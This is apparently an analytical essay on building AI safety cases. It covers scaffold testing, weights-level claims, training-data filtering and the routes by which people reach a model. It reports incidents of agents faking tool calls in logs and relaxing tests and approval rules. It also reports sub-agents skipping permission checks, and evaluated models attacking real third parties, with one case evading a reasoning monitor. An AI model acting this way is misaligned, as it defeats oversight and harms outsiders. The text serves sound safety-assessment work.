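### Choose the configurations

RobotCorp cannot test every configuration. Three scaffolds, four sets of tools, two permission modes and memory on or off already make 48. The system boundary determines which of them matter most. If the system of interest is the deployed agent, the scaffold is part of what RobotCorp is testing. If it is the model alone, one scaffold is only a sample, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. The amount of change depends on the benchmark. Estimates of how consistently scaffolds rank models, where values near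 1 mean they rank them alike, range from 0.151 for a test of web browsing to 0.852 for a test of reproducing research, although the lower estimate is very uncertain.

For the deployed agent, a reasonable minimum would be four configurations:

- the planned configuration, with the exact versions, tools and permissions;
- the served model without the agent scaffold, as a reference, so that RobotCorp can tell a weakness of Gemini from one that the scaffold introduced;
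- the widest tools and permissions that the settings allow, because an engineer in a hurry may switch them on;
- a version that splits jobs among sub-agents, if the product can do so.

To support an inability claim, evaluators would also need to test the agent with the strongest scaffold they can find or build, even if RobotCorp never intends to use it. If the claim is instead that the agent is competent enough to follow a safety procedure, they need to test it with the scaffold RobotCorp will use, since a better scaffold elsewhere does not help RobotCorp's engineers.

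If two configurations differ in several components, testing both cannot show which component caused a difference in their results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which the UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia varied individual settings of agents on two cybersecurity benchmarks, such as by removing the tools for running code. Components can also interact, and then their combinations need testing too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing models and recommends either one fixed scaffold or a factorial design, which tests every model with every scaffold.

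Before running any of these tests, RobotCorp should trace a few jobs and check what each call to the model receives. Gringras recommends this check for safety instructions, and it takes little effort. If the sub-agent that writes the motor code never receives the speed limit, RobotCorp can fix that right away, without running a thousand tests to see the consequences.

### Set the margin before testing

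An author should choose the equivalence margin before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that fits. The number has to come from the harm that the safety case allows, and copying Gringras's 2 points would be a serious mistake for RobotCorp. The earlier invented example had 6,000 changes, 1 in 1,000 of them dangerous, and 0.006 expected harmful defects after all the protections. A scaffold that raised the defect rate by 2 percentage points would add 120 dangerous defects. Even after the same protections, these come to

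120 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.12,

or twenty times the original figure.

A suitable margin for rare defects may be too small to test directly. When two configurations each make *n* independent attempts and fail at about the same rate *p*, the 90% interval for the difference fits within a margin δ if

n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(1.645/δ)².

If RobotCorp would tolerate a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, δ is 0.0001 and each configuration needs about 540,000 attempts. The agent makes only 6,000 changes in three months.

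The practical alternative is to test on jobs where the mistake is more likely, for example ones where the speed limit is in a different file from the code the agent has to edit. If the agent fails 10% of such jobs and the margin is 5 points, the formula gives about 195 jobs per configuration. With only 50 jobs, the interval would extend about 10 points either way. Giving both configurations the same jobs usually reduces the number needed, while any real difference between them increases it. The safety case's author must then argue that a scaffold that makes no difference on these hard jobs also makes none on ordinary ones, and should state this assumption explicitly so that reviewers can challenge it.

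RobotCorp should also run the planned configuration at least twice, because a single run can show a misleading difference between scaffolds. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, one scaffold trailed another by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference that faded when they combined the runs.

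RobotCorp needs a separate comparison for each hazard, using the model it will deploy. If the agent passes the tests for dangerous speeds but fails those for deleted safety checks, averaging the two results would repeat the problem with sycophancy under map-reduce.

### Retest when a component changes

Lee and colleagues advise repeating safety tests whenever the model, the system instructions, the tools or the orchestration changes. Following this advice literally would be hard, because popular coding scaffolds publish more than two releases a day, according to work that Liu and Han cite. Most releases probably matter little. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of its scaffold, it stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard problems. But that test was small and measured ability rather than safety, and the reply limit in OpenCode shows that an ordinary setting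 can matter.

RobotCorp can keep the work manageable by fixing the scaffold's version and accepting updates on a schedule. Between scheduled updates, it can use Gertler and colleagues' definition of a material change to decide when to run new checks. They call a change material if it alters any of the eight components, the model paired with the scaffold, or the ability to retain and reverse changes. They want a record of each material change that gives the old and new values, who requested and authorised it, how long it applied and whether anyone reversed it. After a material change, RobotCorp would have to decide which claims depend on the changed component and start with the check in the table's last column. If the result falls outside the margin or the check is inconclusive, RobotCorp would run the full set of tests.

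New weights should trigger the full set immediately, even if the scaffold stays the same. Nearly every large effect above was specific to a particular pairing of model and scaffold, so results for the old Gemini do not carry over to the new one. Changes to settings also deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because attacks in *HarnessRisk* succeeded most often during configuration on all three scaffolds.

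A tool's supplier can change it after RobotCorp has approved it, and the tool will still be trusted as before. RobotCorp can compare the tool's version and description with the approved ones at the start of each run, but a remote service's behaviour may change while both stay the same. RobotCorp can detect such changes only by retesting the service regularly.

The hardest case is an agent that can edit its own scaffold. Gertler and colleagues imagine one that relaxes a test so that incomplete work passes, then gives a new tool write access, then disables the approval rule for that tool. Each change might look like routine maintenance, and none would show up in a release number. They therefore recommend recording the configuration at the start and end of every run and logging material changes somewhere the agent cannot write. Even a protected log may be inaccurate. An independent investigation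 of OpenAI's July incident found that the agents had shared ways of faking tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. It found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. RobotCorp would have to compare the log with the settings and files it observes independently, and treat any mismatch as a reason to stop the agent and test it again.

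## Decide whether a claim about the weights alone can hold

If Google could show once that Gemini's weights are safe in any scaffold, every customer could rely on that result, and RobotCorp would not need to retest its agent after every change to the scaffold. Nobody can show this for most hazards, but it may be possible for a few, within stated limits.

### Every deployment, or one

A weights-level claim is a safety claim meant to hold for the weights in every deployment. A deployment-specific claim holds only for a stated deployment. Let R(w, d) be the risk when weights w run in deployment d, let b be the highest acceptable risk, and let D be a set of deployments. The two claims are then:

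weights-level: R(w, d) ≤ b for every d in D

deployment-specific: R(w, d₀) ≤ b

The weights-level claim is false if even one deployment in D has a risk above b. For example, Lee and colleagues measured 72% compliance for GPT-5.2 in one chemistry scaffold. That result refutes a claim that systems using those weights rarely comply with harmful requests whatever the scaffold, even though the bare model did well. To refute the deployment-specific claim, a critic has to show that d₀ itself is too risky.

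The author has to say what D includes. "Every deployment" without qualification includes scaffolds that nobody has written yet, and no evidence could cover all of those. A more manageable D might be everything an attacker could build in two years with $100,000. The author should also state how much further training D allows. Fine-tuned weights are strictly speaking different weights, so a developer could otherwise protest that the claim never covered them, which would make it useless to anyone worried about attackers who fine-tune.

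If a weights-level claim is true, RobotCorp can apply it to its own agent once it has checked that the agent belongs to D. The reverse inference fails because a thousand safe deployments do not establish that the next one is safe. A claim about a smaller D is easier to defend, but fewer customers can use it. If D has only one member, the weights-level claim is the same as a claim about that single deployment.

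Evaluators can prove that a model's weights are dangerous by demonstrating a harmful capability in a single deployment, because anyone who has the weights and can rebuild that deployment can use the same capability. To show that the weights are safe, evaluators need an argument that covers everything they did not try.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose evaluators draw 300 configurations at random from D, test each one thoroughly and find nothing dangerous. If a share p of the configurations in D is dangerous, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. It falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the evaluators can be 95% confident that the dangerous share is below about 1%.

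This is useful for estimating the risk of accidents. If 10,000 ordinary customers choose their configurations much as the evaluators sampled theirs, fewer than about 100 of them should have a dangerous one. That may be too many, but the developer can compare that number with the harm.

The same result gives very little protection against an attacker, who picks the worst configuration instead of a typical one. In a set of a million configurations, a 1% share would mean 10,000 dangerous ones, and the attacker needs only one. Even an unimaginative attacker who copied the evaluators' method would do well. If the share were exactly 1%, 300 random tries would find a dangerous configuration with probability

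1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

A better attacker keeps whatever partly works and improves it. More random testing helps only slowly, since it takes about three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million. It is also unclear how anyone could sample at random from scaffolds that do not exist yet.

If the claim has to hold against attackers, the evaluators should search for the worst configuration themselves, and the author needs a reason to think that nobody will find a much worse one. The reason might be that the weights lack the ability, that the developer kept the necessary material out of training, or that restoring the ability would cost too much.

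### Inability, with a margin

In an inability argument, the margin is the gap between the highest score evaluators could elicit and the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. It has to cover both what the evaluators missed and what future scaffolds will add. The gains that Davidson and colleagues reviewed suggest that scaffolds can add a lot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and that it solves 12% with the best scaffold the evaluators could build. If better scaffolds multiply the score by 1.5 every six months, the model will score 18% after six months, 27% after a year and 40.5% after eighteen months, so a margin of more than threefold lasts about a year and a half. The growth rate is a guess, so a cautious author would use the fastest credible rate and write the resulting expiry date into the claim. A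 developer that keeps the weights private can withdraw the model on that date, but if the weights are published, the margin has to last as long as anyone keeps a copy.

Inability evidence can also fail because the tests are too easy. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. The problem seems to be getting worse. According to a commentary on the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated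 research have saturated, which means that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Saturated tests can still prove that a model has an ability, but they can't establish the limit of that ability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

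A model may also cross a threshold before anyone is sure that it has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. A safety case that depended on the models being below that threshold might have been wrong for all of that time.

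New weights are a bigger threat to an inability claim than new scaffolds. A writer in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) argues that we should assume all frontier models will eventually be able to give terrorists meaningful help unless guardrails prevent it, because a model that can reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives. A developer who accepts this forecast should expect this kind of inability claim to be false of some future release, even if it remains true of the older weights.

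### Removing the material from training

A developer who can't show that a model lacks an ability might try to prevent the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version, for the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and deleted only those classified as relevant. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

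O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did badly on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This is better evidence for a weights-level claim than a low test score alone, because the low score is explained by the models never having been trained on the material, which remains true in every scaffold.

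When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts into a filtered model's context, as a search tool might, the model used them. The claim "these weights have not memorised this knowledge" may therefore hold across all of D, but the claim "no agent with these weights can apply this knowledge" fails if D includes a deployment with a browser. The models were also far weaker than today's. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they scored 50% on the four-option test, where guessing gives 25%. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns of this and gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis.

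Filtering has had much less effect on hacking. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts removed 9.5 points of the 57.2-point gain over K3, or about a sixth. Put more favourably, they doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But if an attacker can try three flaws and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.19³, or about 99%.

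The likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more post-training, much of it reinforcement learning on coding and other practical tasks. A model that gets better at finding and fixing software faults will presumably get better at exploiting them, whether or not it reads about attacks. Filtering the later training data also can't remove what K3 had already learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, using offensive and defensive hacking as its example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

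A safety case that cites data removal should therefore include test results with and without the removal, as Moonshot's did. Deleting a great deal of material is evidence of a developer's effort rather than of what the model can do. A claim that K3.1 Pro's weights are poor at hacking would be unsupported, even though the developer removed data to make them so.

### What it costs to put the ability back

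Further training may give a model an ability it really lacked, and most safeguards that developers add at the end of training hold up poorly against it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A small dataset may also be enough to reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues cite several attempts to build models that resist tampering, all of which other researchers could undo within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The ability probably remained in the weights in all these cases.

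Their filtered models did much better. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. The comparison with those safeguards is impressive, but the attack was still small. The models had trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the attack took

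6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations,

which one modern data-centre chip could do in less than a day. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text may be the harder part. The experiment supports a claim against attackers with about that much text and computing power, and a claim about a government laboratory would need a much larger test. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the facts in context.

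Later work suggests that developers can make removed knowledge even harder for an attacker to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also interrupted ordinary training with steps that pushed the model away from the unwanted knowledge. They used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. An attacker then needed over twenty times as many tokens as after filtering alone to bring a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one on unseen medical papers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that a developer could train removed dual-use content back in fairly efficiently, though doing so would still be quite expensive for an adversary. A developer could therefore make a second model for trusted biologists, but that model would need its own safety case.

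The findings may not carry over to other kinds of model. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is hard to say how much protection remained after the fine-tuning.

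In every one of these studies, an attacker can overcome the model's resistance to further training by spending enough money. A claim based on that resistance should include the cost of overcoming it, and should expire as that cost falls. If the cost of computation halves every two years, an attack that requires $1 million of computation today will require $250,000 of it in four years.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

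All this assumes that a weights-level claim is at least worth attempting. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that for most misuse it is not. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on what people do with it.
2. In much misuse, the output is of a kind that also has harmless uses.
3. The person who makes the request decides what the model sees, and can leave out whatever would reveal the purpose.
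4. So a model can stop the harmful use only by refusing the harmless uses too.
5. Refusing them all would usually cost too much.
6. Therefore developers can't prevent most misuse by changing the model alone, and the main defences have to be elsewhere.

Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link to a malicious page that the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write such emails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. The scanners and blocklists that email services already use are better defences. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

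Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the first premise has exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. The conclusion is still plausible for accidents like RobotCorp's, because the danger depends on the robot.

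Premise 3 was probably stronger in 2024 than it is now. A chat model sees a prompt, but an agent may read an attacker's files, open the malicious page and carry out several stages of the plan, which gives it much more context. An attacker can still split the work among several agents, so the premise is weaker but not false. Whether premise 5 holds depends on the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it a worthwhile trade-off for a model to refuse all requests for nude images, and refusing all help with making viruses more infectious would inconvenience relatively few people.

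A more fundamental reply to the argument about judging requests is that a model doesn't need to judge a request it can't carry out. If the weights really lack the ability to design a new pathogen, an attacker gains nothing by hiding the purpose of the request. Inabilities carry over to every deployment of the weights, as abilities do, within the limits discussed above. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) similarly answers that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

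Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the dangerous ability can be separated from useful ones. In their example of biological weapons, most of what an attacker would ask is general synthetic biology, so a model that could not help the attacker at all could not be used for bioengineering either. Whether they are right is an empirical question about each ability. Moonshot's result supports them on hacking, where a model without the attack material was still very good at attacks. O'Brien and colleagues' result supports the opposite view for specialised biological facts, as long as nobody supplies those facts through a tool. I don't think either side is right in general, but Narayanan and Kapoor's view will probably hold for more abilities as models improve, because there will be fewer abilities that a model lacks.

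They also recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. When a claim about the weights alone fails, a developer can still argue that the release adds little risk. For example, an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test and K3.1 Pro scored 81%, so K3.1 Pro may have added little to what attackers could already download. But a low marginal risk does not show that the weights are safe, and if every developer relies on this argument, the total risk can keep rising even though each release appears to add little.

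### Why METR thought Anthropic's risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment combined claims about its models' abilities, their alignment and its own monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

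The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, although it made no redactions. The review is still useful here because it identifies the support without which the conclusion would fail.

A customer can reuse the argument from limited capability more easily than any other part, because Anthropic's monitoring stays at Anthropic. But Anthropic is working to remove that limit, because it sells more capable models. In Balesni and colleagues' formula, if the chance that a model can scheme rises from 5% to 50%, the risk stays the same only if the chance that it will scheme, multiplied by the chance that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome, falls tenfold.

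The evidence for those other factors may weaken at the same time. A more capable model may be better at hiding bad behaviour, so showing that it is aligned requires better evidence than the same clean record. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

A developer in this position should have the next argument ready before the current one fails. This means testing monitors and alignment methods on models that are still too weak to do much damage if the tests go wrong. The developer should also specify which results would invalidate the inability argument, and decide in advance how to respond if they appear before the replacement argument is ready. The response could be to pause deployment, but planning to write a better safety case later is not enough.

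### Choosing a claim, and combining the two kinds

An author should make a deployment-specific claim unless all four of these conditions hold:

- The hazard makes sense without naming a particular deployment.
- The claim states which tools, how much further training and what attacker's budget D includes.
- The author can give a reason, beyond a run of clean tests, why nothing in D reaches the dangerous level.
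- The reason will last as long as anyone can use the weights, or the developer can withdraw them first.

RobotCorp's hazard, an arm that moves too fast, fails the first condition, so RobotCorp's claim has to be about the deployment. A claim that K3.1 Pro's weights can't carry out cyberattacks passes the first condition but fails the third. A claim that some weights contain no detailed knowledge of a particular class of pathogen might pass all four if it specifies a modest budget and a date. If the weights-level claim fails and the developer doesn't control the deployments either, the developer has no basis for either kind of safety claim. It can only argue about marginal risk or keep the weights private.

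Most safety cases for capable models will need both weights-level and deployment-specific claims. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts current practice into these two levels, with data filtering and post-training at the model level and monitoring and access control at the deployment level. Evidence about data filtering and post-training can support a weights-level claim, which a customer can then use as one premise of a deployment-specific case. Evidence about monitoring and access control has to come from the deployment itself.

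The author must then avoid treating the two as independent. Suppose that Google claims that Gemini can't disguise a deliberate defect as an honest mistake, and that RobotCorp puts the chance that this claim is wrong at 10%. RobotCorp's reviewers catch 99 in 100 defects that nobody has disguised, but only 60 in 100 that somebody has disguised well. It is tempting to multiply 10% by the reviewers' usual miss rate of 1%, which gives 0.001 as the chance that a deliberate defect gets through. The correct calculation uses the miss rate that applies in each case:

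0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049.

The correct answer is about fifty times higher than the tempting one. Most of the remaining risk comes from the case in which Google's claim is false, so RobotCorp should test its reviewers on well-disguised defects, including some written by a stronger model or a skilled engineer. If the reviewers do well on those, the safety case can remain valid after Google's claim is lost; otherwise it has to expire the same day.

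## List every route by which people and agents reach the model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic releases Fable 5 generally, with classifiers that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber classifiers and, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, only invited organisations can use it. An argument that the weights lack some ability would cover both products, but an argument that classifiers stop people from using that ability for cyberattacks covers only Fable 5. A safety case that relies on safeguards therefore has to cover the model as served on every access route, meaning any path by which a person or program can send it requests.

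### The inventory

Most large developers will have at least the routes in this table.

| Route | Who or what sends the requests | How the safeguards may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | The public, through a website or app | Includes the developer's system prompt, notices and search, which other routes may lack |
| API | Customers' software, including agents | The customer writes the system prompt and may have an exemption from some filters |
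| Cloud resellers | Customers of a cloud company that offers the model | Filters may run in a different version, and the reseller may hold the logs |
| Internal use | Staff, and agents that staff or other agents start | Filters may be off, while internal tools reach sensitive systems |
| Contractors | People who rate answers or write training examples | An outside firm may do the vetting |
| Outside testers and early-access partners | Evaluators and selected customers | The developer reduces safeguards on purpose |
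| Fine-tuning service | Customers who train their own version | The extra training may weaken the model's refusals |

A single row can cover users with different levels of protection. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described customers who use its models without the real-time classifiers because their legitimate work requires it. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 such exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic also doesn't require the classifiers in its product for people with US Secret and Top Secret clearances. There are millions of these people, but they can use the product only on isolated government networks. A list of products might include all of these users under "API" or "cloud". Two routes belong in the same row only if they have the same safeguards, in the same version and with the same logging.

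Fine-tuning needs its own line in the list because the customer's version of the model has different weights. Anthropic filters the customer's training data for harmful content and runs automated tests to check that the new version still behaves harmlessly. It turns these protections off in a very few cases it considers especially low-risk, and each of those cases is another route.

Agents can open routes that nobody planned. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the sub-agents either. People found out only when one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs,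 but has no monitoring record to check this against.

An outsider can also reach a model through somebody else's agent, by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. If the agent is exempt from the classifiers, the outsider benefits from the exemption. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get serious help with a biological weapon this way. One reason it gives is that people would already have a strong incentive to hijack such agents for free computing, yet nobody is known to have done so on a large scale. This is fair evidence that the route is difficult today, but the argument would no longer hold once somebody succeeded.

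### Eleven months without a filter

Developers pay contractors to talk to a model and rate its answers, and use the ratings in training. The contractors work on human feedback platforms, which are easy to leave off a list of products because nobody buys them. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August disclosure, reports that those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms from then until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

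The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking, and also the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no alert reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic writes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker it worries about. It adds that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to make the model misbehave.

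Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read what the contractors had written in the old conversations, where transcripts survived, and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from contractors doing ordinary work. Staff read all 62 transcripts from ordinary work and a random 30 from red-teaming. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably did not raise real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects someone building a weapon to need help over weeks or months.

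The review is reassuring about the ordinary work. It is weaker for the red-teaming transcripts, where harmful questions are part of the job and a malicious contractor would have had the best cover. Staff read about 8% of those. If three of the 378 had come from somebody with real intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time:

(348/378) × (347/377) × (346/376) ≈ 0.78.

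Even a reader who opened the right transcript might not have been able to tell a real attacker from a diligent tester.

The gap was open when Anthropic published its February Risk Report, which rated this category of risk "very low but not negligible". The report discussed differences between routes. Anthropic sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on all three. The report also listed ways an attacker might get help, such as finding a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards), misusing an exemption or stealing the weights. A footnote said that a period when the classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions would be somewhat like a period with a widely known jailbreak, though worse, and that Anthropic expected such periods to be rare. When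 the report was published, one such period had already lasted about nine months on the feedback platforms.

Anthropic now accepts that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has changed February's rating for this category to low. Adding this one missing route was enough to change the rating, even though the weights the report assessed and the evidence about how well the classifiers worked where they ran had not changed. Anthropic also thinks the discovery makes other, similar gaps more likely, which is probably the most important point in the disclosure for anyone writing a safety case.

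A smaller incident on the same platforms shows how one route can lead to another. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. The path stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the path the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

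### What one open route does to the numbers

Suppose that a developer's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests, and that every request passes through them. Then 1.00% succeed. Now suppose that a share *u* of harmful requests arrives by a route with no safeguards, where all of them succeed. The overall success rate is

(1 − *u*) × 0.01 + *u* × 1.

If *u* is 1%, this comes to 0.0099 + 0.01 = 1.99%, so a route with a hundredth of the harmful traffic nearly doubles the number of successes.

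Improving the filter does little to fix this. A filter ten times better, stopping 99.9% of requests, lowers the rate only to 1.10%. Closing the route lowers it to 1.00%, even with the old filter. A developer whose classifiers test well should therefore probably spend the next month looking for unguarded traffic.

The 1% figure also assumes that attackers use the routes in the same proportions as everybody else, but they have strong reason to prefer the open route. If a tenth of harmful requests go through it, 10.9% of all harmful requests succeed. If half do, 50.5% succeed. A determined attacker who knows about the open route will send every request through it, so the safeguards on the other routes won't stop that attacker. The size of a route is therefore a poor guide to its importance in a case about misuse, since fifty contractors with open-ended access might matter more than a million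 customers behind a filter.

Counting single requests understates the problem when an attacker needs a lot of help. Suppose a project requires 40 useful answers and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. On the guarded route, where about 1% of requests succeed, the attacker needs about 4,000 requests, and the developer sees about 3,960 blocked ones, which is plenty of warning. On the open route, 40 requests are enough, and if logging is also off, the developer sees nothing. A jailbreak that worked every time would make the guarded route much easier. Anthropic was concerned enough about this to offer hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, but during that programme the feedback platforms could be used without any jailbreak. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) reasonably concludes that if someone reports getting past the classifiers, there is a good chance that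 they used a route the classifiers didn't cover.

### Testing is a route too

Evaluators often need a model without its safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. The version they test is therefore more dangerous than the product. In 2026, testers' versions affected real people and organisations outside the tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that ran 122 times on seven models in July. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so that the results would reflect what a capable attacker could do. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer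 rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, included such an action. This rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, because most of the actions came from one long chain of activity, some of the tasks had faulty instructions, and later agents found accounts and files left behind by an earlier agent. AISI also emphasises that the tested configurations are not commercially available.

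A second group of incidents happened at a company that builds evaluations for Anthropic. The models again ran without cyber safeguards, but this time they had internet access by mistake and had been told in their instructions that they had none. Anthropic (2026) reports four incidents, covering seven runs and four models, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. In one, the model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

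Some safeguards on other routes would probably have helped. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifiers that supervise autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. The claim that these weights do not attack outsiders is therefore false. Anthropic's tests give some support to the narrower claim that Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped these particular attacks, although it ran the tests only after it knew what to look for.

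A safety case for public release could leave out testing and still be correct about the public, but it would omit the route on which the known harm occurred. Somebody therefore has to make a separate case for testing. That case can't rely on the usual filters, because the tests are meant to remove them, so it needs other protection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a hardened sandbox, with no internet access by default, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also tell the model what is out of bounds and run a monitor that can end the exercise. Testers should tell the model to stay off the internet rather than tell it that there is no internet, because the latter may turn out to be false.

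Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its first scan for incidents was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. Staff discovered the fourth, from January, only when they assembled files for METR and noticed a set of transcripts that the scan had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

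Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, separately from the correction about the feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, the company cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations but maintained that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Those arguments concern harm inside organisations that give a model powerful access, so the incidents may well not affect them. But the rating was meant to describe the company's models, and readers would reasonably expect it to reflect what those models did to outsiders during a test.

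### Does the developer interface represent the product?

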